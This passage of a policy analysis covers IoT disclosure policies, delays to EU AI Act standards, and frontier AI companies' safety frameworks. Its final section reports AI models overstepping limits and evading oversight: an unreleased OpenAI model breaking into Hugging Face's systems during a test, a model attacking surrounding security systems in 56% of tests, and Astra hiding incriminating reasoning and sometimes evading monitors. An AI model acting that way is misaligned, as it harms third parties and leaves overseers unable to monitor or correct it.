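Some policies barely function. Tefal printed a link to its policy in product manuals, but the link no longer worked by 2025. The security contact file of Life360, which makes Tile trackers, had expired almost three years earlier. Peloton met the response times recommended by HackerOne, the platform that handles its reports, in only 11% of cases, though some flaws take a long time to investigate. These examples do not show how common the problem is, but companies get credit in the yearly count for having a policy whether or not anyone answers the reports.

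The indicator has probably become less informative since the law took effect. Publishing a policy suggested that a company took security seriously when policies were voluntary, but now it may only mean that the company is responding to a legal requirement. Panesar and colleagues found that some new adopters, including Devialet and Weber, seemed to be responding directly to legislation, and that such policies were sometimes in a website's legal pages, where researchers are less likely to look. Nearly a third of the manufacturers with a policy in 2025 gave no timetable, so their policies would not meet the UK requirement.

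The count also gives every manufacturer equal weight, regardless of how many devices it sells. Panesar and colleagues could not obtain sales figures. Their retailer checks suggest that buyers at major shops are better protected than the 40.5% implies, and that the worst gaps are among obscure brands. On Walmart's website, they found a vehicle tracker with no identifiable brand, so there was no known company for researchers to contact or regulators to fine.

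Product tests measure security more directly. Before the law, Which? found significant weaknesses in all but two of the product types it investigated, including problems that no disclosure policy would reveal. Repeating such tests on comparable products would show whether security was improving, but OPSS has published a failure rate only for its first year.

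## High-risk AI systems in the European Union

The European Union passed a broad AI law first and relied on standards bodies to fill in the detail before the law applied, whereas Britain waited for a finished standard and then made a small part of it compulsory. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The standards were late, and so were some of the national authorities that would enforce the law. An amending law that took effect six days before the deadline moved the start of these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

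The EU's AI Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border control. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts and toys. An AI system falls into this second group if it is a safety component of a product that needs a third-party assessment under one of those laws. The duties for these systems were originally due to apply in August 2027, a year after those for Annex III uses. Separate duties on general-purpose AI models already apply.

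### What a company gains by following a standard

The Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, inform users and allow for human oversight. Their systems must also be accurate, robust and secure. Much of this is stated in general terms. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but companies still have to work out what level is appropriate and how to measure it.

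Harmonised standards should supply that detail. If a company follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to comply, and an authority that doubts this has to prove otherwise. The European Commission describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof.

A finished standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act and decided to publish its reference. An annex to the standard maps its clauses to the legal requirements, and the presumption covers only the requirements the standard addresses. Commission officials attend the drafting meetings, where they can point out problems early, but they do not write the text.

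An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023, but the Commission concluded that, as with lead in candlewicks, the existing standard was not suitable for use under the law. Its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new European standard.

### JTC 21 and the missed deadline

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, and the committee, JTC 21, took on the work:

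- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after a system is on the market
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system complies

JTC 21 planned five main standards to cover most of this, and others on subjects such as datasets, bias and computer vision. Its presentation to national officials, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), records how the schedule slipped. The first deadline was April 2025, about 15 months before the high-risk duties were due to start. In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month the duties were due to start. By September 2025 the committee expected to deliver its first standards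 in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, when companies were already supposed to be complying.

The committee gave three reasons for the slow progress: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, agreement among participants from more than 20 countries took time, and the subject had attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard. So the broad participation that gives a consensus standard its legitimacy was also slowing the work.

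The original schedule was also optimistic. The EU published the final text of the Act only in July 2024, 14 months after the request, which left JTC 21 nine months to finish the standards. Unlike the American grid's standards body, JTC 21 had no established rules to restate.

### The October 2025 shortcut

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies and other interested parties comment on the draft, and then a formal vote. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed this procedure for the AI standards, aiming to have them available by the fourth quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final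 comments. A standard could also skip the formal vote if the enquiry on its draft had a positive outcome.

The objection is that this weakens consensus at the point where it matters most. If a standard skips the formal vote, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A national body could therefore support a draft overall but identify a real fault in it, and the standard could be published with that fault. If the Commission then cited the standard, companies could follow the faulty text and be presumed to comply with the law. The small drafting group also gives more influence to people who already had the time and money to take part, and they are more likely to work for large companies than for consumer groups.

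CEN and CENELEC replied that every draft would still go to the working groups and to an open enquiry, and that JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication. They called the measures exceptional and temporary. The American definition of consensus in Circular A-119 requires fair consideration of objections, and by that definition the shortcut is defensible only if the next version follows quickly. As a further safeguard, the Commission reviews whether a standard fits the Act, but a standard can pass that review while participants still disagree about it.

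The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has also looked into how these standards are made. According to the European Commission's reply, the Ombudsman asked about the Commission's own review and how transparent and inclusive the process was. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardization, welcomed the quality management standard for strengthening safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. ANEC's experts had worked on that standard from the beginning.

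### The Commission's conditional trigger

By late 2025 it was clear that companies would face the August 2026 deadline without standards. On 19 November the Commission proposed to amend the Act. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk duties to the support available to companies:

1. The Commission would adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available.
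2. The duties would start six months after that decision for Annex III uses and 12 months after it for regulated products.
3. If the Commission had made no decision, or had made it too late to matter, the duties would start anyway on the long-stop dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The rules for Annex III uses would thus have started applying six months after the decision or on 2 December 2027, whichever came first. A decision would have brought the start date forward only if it came before 2 June 2027. For products, where the period was 12 months, it would have had to come before 2 August 2027.

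| | Annex III uses | Regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Original start of duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Proposed interval after the Commission's decision | 6 months | 12 months |
| Proposed long-stop date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A decision would have had no effect from | 2 June 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| Start of duties in the adopted law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

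The condition was vague. The supporting measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) and Commission guidelines, but the proposal did not specify how many of the ten areas needed a standard, or whether guidelines alone would be enough. The FAA's indicators for spaceflight had the same weakness, because they lacked thresholds. The Commission would also have been judging its own work, because it writes the guidelines and decides which standards to cite.

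The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. Yet within three months governments had proposed several, including a fixed date, a shorter delay and a delay to penalties alone.

### How much the condition could have changed

The first finished standard, EN 18286 on quality management, gives some idea of how long the Commission's part takes. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable 94 days later, on 14 October, following publication of Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

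Suppose the standards bodies met their target of finishing everything else by 31 December 2026, and the Commission again took 94 days. The last standards would gain legal effect on 4 April 2027. If the Commission had confirmed that same day that support was adequate, the Annex III duties would have started on 4 October 2027, only 59 days before the long-stop date, and the product duties on 4 April 2028, about four months early. Two more months of delay in the standards would have removed the gain for Annex III.

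The Commission could have acted sooner by deciding that some of the standards and guidelines were enough. The start date would then have depended on what the Commission judged "adequate", and companies could not have predicted it from the progress of the standards. If the Commission had waited for the full set, the condition would have made little difference.

The condition could also have given companies on the standards committee a reason to finish late, although the long-stop date limited what they could gain. A fixed date gives them a reason to finish on time, because without the standard they have to prove compliance some other way. But that works only if companies believe the date will hold, and the EU had just shown that it was willing to postpone one.

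### Why governments preferred fixed dates

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 26 March (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Both dropped the condition and made the Commission's long-stop dates the start dates (Lewis Silkin, *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects comments from 21 member states and includes the governments' reasons. The Council's draft already contained fixed dates when they commented. Germany agreed in principle with the direction of the Commission's idea, since companies could not do without standards, but thought it would add complexity and prolong uncertainty. Ireland considered predictable dates essential for legal certainty. Estonia wanted deadlines that were "clear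 and fixed, rather than flexible", and Denmark and Sweden also supported the change to fixed dates.

The argument about certainty is strong. Under the Commission's plan, a company might have had only six months' notice before its duties started. The adopted law gave companies with Annex III systems just over 16 months' notice.

Germany also wanted the member states to have a stronger role in judging readiness if the condition stayed, because their authorities would supervise most high-risk systems. It asked for the criteria for deciding whether support was adequate. The Commission could have met both demands by listing the standards it required and giving the member states a vote, but then a dispute over one standard could have held up the decision. Germany preferred a fixed 12-month delay for both groups, which would have started the Annex III duties in August 2027, four months earlier than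 the final law did.

As an alternative, Austria proposed applying the high-risk requirements on schedule in August 2026 but making authorities wait before imposing penalties. In the meantime, authorities could have given guidance or asked companies to correct their systems. FERC did something similar when it told enforcers to focus on the most serious violations of the new grid standards. But American power companies already had written standards to follow. Austria's plan would have made AI companies answerable to authorities before anyone had agreed on how to comply in practice.

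Businesses and other interested parties gave their views mainly through the Commission's consultations, which included a call for evidence with 513 responses and a panel of 106 small and medium-sized firms. The Commission reported that these consultations showed a lack of standards, guidance and national authorities, and broad support for simpler rules and lower compliance costs. These findings support a delay but do not favor a conditional start over a fixed one. Estonia's comments give business reasons for both a delay and a fixed date, namely that standards make compliance cheaper and that firms need time to adjust once they have them.

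The EU's data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, delivered a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. The Council's position reflected some of their concerns, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Under the final law, companies may process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to detect bias only where this is "strictly necessary". The Commission had proposed the looser test of "necessary". The Commission had also wanted to abolish the duty to register systems that fall within an Annex III area but that the provider considers not to be high-risk. Legislators kept that duty in a simplified form.

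### Adoption in the last weeks

Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June (Council of the EU, 2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

Recital 40 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains that the date was delayed because standards, common specifications, guidance and national authorities were all late, and keeping the original date would have risked a significant increase in costs. It does not mention the abandoned condition. It says the Commission should ensure that support for companies is in place in good time, "to avoid further delays".

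Fixed dates may give companies certainty in future, but the change itself did not. Finland had warned in February that companies and public bodies needed to know the rules well before August 2026. They could go by the political agreement from May, but the law did not change until the last week of July. By then, companies that had prepared for the original date had paid for work that slower competitors could put off for another 16 months.

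### Duties that governments would not delay

The same law shows that governments did not always treat a missing standard as enough reason to delay. The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognize it as artificial. The Commission proposed postponing this duty from August 2026 to 2 February 2027 for systems already on the market.

Poland called the delay a red line. It argued that unmarked AI content could mislead people at scale, that this was especially dangerous around elections, and that fact-checkers and online platforms needed the markings to do their work. Belgium, Greece, Spain and Austria also opposed the delay. Belgium acknowledged that companies would have technical difficulties without guidelines, but thought the risks from deepfakes were too urgent to justify a delay. Germany wanted more time for systems with purely industrial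 uses. The final law gave existing systems until 2 December 2026, two months less than the Commission had proposed.

Legislators also used the amendment to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider can also breach the ban by failing to take reasonable safety measures against such output. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendment entered into force, without a harmonised standard to define which measures are reasonable.

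Governments therefore weighed the harm from waiting against the difficulty of complying, and reached different conclusions for different duties. RAND's interviewees had recommended a similar approach for spaceflight, rejecting a single judgment of readiness for the whole industry. High-risk systems do not clearly cause less harm than deepfakes. A biased recruitment system can cost people jobs, but they may never learn why they were rejected, whereas deepfakes are visible and had already caused public alarm.

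Denmark found another duty that the Council's draft would have postponed by accident, along with the companies' duties. This was the Commission's duty to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline, the second it had missed for this guidance, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026). The final law leaves the Commission's duty out of the postponement.

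### Systems already on the market

The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act mostly exempts older systems. A high-risk system on the market before the duties start must comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model once a single unit is on the market. A company could sell the first copy of a recruitment system on 1 December 2027 and keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

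Spain objected that this exemption would leave older systems without effective oversight and proposed that all of them should comply by August 2030, but legislators did not accept the proposal. Delaying the Annex III start date by 16 months therefore also exempts new systems released during those months. The practical effect depends on how often companies redesign their products. Many AI systems change frequently, so a strict reading of "significant" would bring many of them under the law fairly soon, while a loose reading would let companies keep the exemption through repeated small updates.

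### EN 18286 and the standards still to come

EN 18286 specifies how a provider should set up and maintain a quality management system, meaning the procedures it uses to control the design, testing, documentation and monitoring of its AI systems. The standard applies to all sectors. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a clearer way to show conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have such a system.

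It is slightly uncertain whether following EN 18286 gives a company a legal presumption of compliance with Article 17, which concerns the provider's organization. In its revised request for standards, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system itself. The 2026 amending law refers more broadly to standards that give a presumption for the Act's "requirements or obligations", which would include Article 17. A company that follows EN 18286 has good evidence of compliance either way, but the presumption could matter in a dispute over the burden of proof.

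EN 18286 also covers only one of the ten areas, and it is a process standard. A company can document its tests carefully and still sell a system that is too inaccurate for its purpose, so companies also need the other standards, especially those on accuracy, robustness and data. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), was still a draft in July 2026. EN 18286 was already about to enter its public enquiry when the standards bodies announced their shortcut in October 2025, so its completion is weak evidence that the new drafting group can finish the six most delayed drafts.

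If the remaining standards are ready by the end of 2026, companies with Annex III systems will have 11 months to apply them, rather than the 15 months originally planned. Makers of regulated products have until August 2028, but for them the amending law calls for further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws. These must build on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, so delays in the first set will delay the second.

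Legislators took machinery out of this arrangement. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. Until that law has its own AI standards, machine makers may use those written for the AI Act.

### Authorities and assessors

The postponement also gives regulators time to prepare. Some member states had not named their enforcement bodies by early 2026, and Germany asked for more time to do so. The amending law gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group. The Commission estimated that its original version of this change would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. Legislators asked the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with the right expertise, but did not specify a number.

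Outside assessors matter mainly for regulated products. Biometric systems are the only Annex III use that assessment bodies can apply to cover, so a company that sells recruitment software will generally check its own compliance. For products, the law lets bodies that already assess items such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin, so these bodies will need a separate designation under the AI Act to assess AI once the duties apply.

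## Voluntary safety frameworks of frontier AI companies

Companies developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, wrote safety rules before any law required them to, whereas the EU passed its law on high-risk AI systems before the standards were ready. Unlike American power companies, which had agreed on a shared set of rules, each AI company wrote its own frontier safety framework and can change it at any time. A framework is therefore good evidence of what a company is willing to promise but weaker evidence of what it does.

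### From if-then commitments to the Seoul summit

The frameworks grew out of the if-then commitment: if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. One goal, he explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. The European Commission also proposed a conditional trigger for the AI Act, but that trigger depends on the arrival of a standard rather than a dangerous capability.

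In July 2023, seven companies made broad promises at the White House's request, including to test models before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and develop ways to mark AI output, such as watermarks. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and adopt the necessary safeguards. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

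More companies signed the commitments after the summit, but a third of those that promised a framework had not published one by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts 12 companies that had published one and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

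Companies have also been uneven in keeping other promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found them most committed to measures such as watermarking and least committed to securing model weights. They had promised the White House both. Some of the difference may reflect what companies disclose, since outsiders can look for a watermark but can hardly inspect a company's security.

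### The parts of a framework

A capability threshold describes something a model could do that would call for stronger safeguards. Evaluations test whether a model has reached the threshold. Each threshold has its own safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. A decision procedure specifies who judges the evidence and what happens if the safeguards are not ready.

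In the ideal framework that Stelling and colleagues use as their benchmark, a company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then chooses one measurable indicator of risk and another of control. When the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching level that the company has set to keep the remaining risk within the limit. If the company can't reach that level, it pauses development or deployment.

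Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) departs from this ideal by separating, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low.

| If a model could... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier companies |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, including filters, access controls and security measures | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
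| Stand in for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections of the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security close to RAND's Level 4 |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's capabilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the model will not do this |
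| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyze all critical AI development, test the model's alignment and publish an externally reviewed report | A strong argument covering users, malicious employees and the model itself |

RAND's Level 4 would protect a model against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic recommends roughly that level for the two most demanding capabilities, but does not promise to reach it alone.

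The threshold for automated research has the most exact definition. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation could plausibly explain the increase. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and better algorithms make it three times as effective, a ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The new rate must be double both the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI and the rate it would otherwise expect. Anthropic has to estimate that expected rate, so even this threshold depends heavily on judgment.

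Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out test results, safeguards and remaining risks. The company does not specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it thinks the field is changing too fast. After an internal critique of the draft, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety framework, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Both bodies must approve the report if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create.

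The policy requires a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. It requires outside experts to review the substance of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review. Anthropic has gone further than the policy requires. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But unless the Trust objected, Anthropic could end most of this scrutiny without breaking its policy.

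### How the 12 frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, writing for the research organization SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0%, for a subject the framework never mentions, to 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all of it for consistency. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision from the 12 frameworks for each criterion.

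| | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop these practices. The peer ceiling is more useful for judging what companies could do now, because at least one of them has already written down each provision it includes. A typical company promises a third of what is in that ceiling. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy arrangements from other industries. The median score for having a senior risk officer is 0%, and seven of the 12 frameworks score zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, even the peer ceiling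 is only 39%, which suggests that the industry has not yet worked out good methods.

None of the 12 companies commits to a process for finding kinds of risk it has not already listed. All score below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, usually because they use words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. RAND found the same fault in the FAA's indicators for spaceflight.

The scores measure documents, so a careful company with a vague framework can score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share them. Rankings also depend on what the assessor counts. Meta outscored Google DeepMind in this study, by 21% to 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI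 had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before Anthropic turned some of its firmer promises into recommendations.

### How far the companies agree

The companies' frameworks are more alike in the topics they cover than in what they say about them. In its December 2025 update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found nine elements across the 12 published policies. They include evaluating models during training and before and after deployment, internal and external oversight, and regular policy updates. METR describes several of the nine as intentions, so a policy can include them without committing the company to much.

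The Frontier Model Forum (an industry association) and the UK's AI Safety Institute have also described what frameworks have in common. These descriptions help companies learn from one another, but they set no minimum requirements, and nobody can check a company's compliance with them. Narrower technical work may produce usable standards sooner. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common way to rate jailbreaks, the techniques people use to get a model past its safeguards.

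Companies still disagree about which dangers a framework should cover. Google DeepMind includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI that can do AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Cohere rejects thresholds for self-replicating AI and for radiological and nuclear risks because it considers research on them too immature.

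Frontier AI companies measure danger in different ways. METR reports that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others. Meta starts from scenarios, such as an AI system that breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and works back to the capabilities that would make them possible. Anthropic wants an overall argument about risk. Benchmark scores are the easiest of these for a regulator to check, but a high score may not correspond to real danger, and a benchmark can become too easy for new models within months.

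### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to call its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

Anthropic's main reason is that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while less careful competitors continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund report another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research center GovAI. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

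Under Anthropic's old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that risks from misaligned AI were under control. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. When it rewrote the policy two weeks later, it removed this threshold and kept only a much higher one for automated research. It also dropped the commitment to make the detailed case, though it had already begun publishing reports on sabotage risk and has since required itself to publish Risk Reports regularly.

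Williams and Freund also found that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A clause in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version also allowed this if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They first criticized the rewrite, but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They also credited Anthropic with keeping its existing safeguards and explaining its decisions about models it uses only internally.

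Their assessment is reasonable for Anthropic alone but less reassuring for the industry, because many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now drop their own promises to pause without adding new reports. Anthropic's main argument also supports binding rules, and American power companies and makers of connected devices wanted regulation for much the same reason. According to the policy, the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation.

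### Other revisions in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have made their frameworks stricter in places. Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, so that it assesses and reduces some risks before a model reaches the critical level. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminals or other non-state groups, as *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains. On 29 April, Anthropic gave its Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

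When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a severe risk (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, which left it with little force as a commitment.

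The clearest case of a company weakening its framework was xAI. A draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. Stelling and colleagues found other cases in which companies weakened commitments without a clear justification. They recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, since outsiders otherwise struggle to tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a weakened commitment.

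Even small lapses can lead to looser rules, as in one case from Anthropic's log. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its policy. It then extended the limit to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. The explanation is plausible, and few companies would have volunteered the lapse. Still, a company bound by an external rule would have had to persuade a regulator before extending the limit.

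### OpenAI's first model at the Critical threshold

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a framework can constrain a company. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

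A separate model, Astra, then approached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

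According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The company released it two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

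The threshold led OpenAI to delay a valuable product and spend money on safeguards, so the framework had some practical effect. But the Hugging Face break-in had already caused the two-week training pause and would have put pressure on the company even without a framework, which makes the effect of the threshold hard to separate from that of the incident.

Outsiders also can't verify from the framework that the safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further layers, such as automatic filters and monitoring, to catch requests the model does not refuse. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but the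 "sufficiently minimize" standard has no numerical threshold, so nobody can say whether 91.5% passes or whether 80% would have failed.

One safeguard had also become weaker. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that its models write out as they work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the monitors. OpenAI may be right that Astra was still safer overall because it broke security restrictions less often, but the company made that judgment itself.

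OpenAI is now rewriting its framework because models are approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. It had also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards.

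Anthropic and OpenAI are both moving toward arguments about each model's safety, which can be adapted to new dangers more easily than a fixed list of measures. Makers of small aircraft have similar freedom under part 23 of the FAA's rules, but the FAA has to accept their proposals, whereas AI companies decide for themselves whether their arguments are good enough.

### Frameworks as prototypes for law

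Supporters often describe voluntary frameworks as prototypes for law, where companies find out what works and legislators then require it of everyone. The record partly supports this. Williams and Freund note that frameworks served as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU. Once one company adopts a measure, its competitors also find it harder to call it impractical. A regulator could combine provisions that companies have already written into a draft stronger than any existing framework, as the 54% peer ceiling shows.

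Legislators can copy the structure of a framework more easily than its thresholds, because companies disagree about the thresholds and keep changing them. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026, whereas a regulator such as the FAA takes years to write one rule. Revising quickly helps while companies are still learning, but a company might soon abandon a threshold that legislators had copied.

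The main objection to voluntary frameworks is that companies rewrite them just when the frameworks would start to constrain them. The timing is consistent with this, as xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all revised their frameworks, or began to, as models approached or passed important thresholds. That alone does not prove bad faith, since a company may discover that a threshold is badly written only when a model gets close to it. How each company handled the model in question is more revealing. OpenAI applied its existing threshold to Astra and delayed the release. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the old threshold, then removed that threshold for later models but added new reporting duties. xAI removed its thresholds after a model had exceeded them. These are only three cases, but they suggest that how well a framework constrains a company depends heavily on the company.

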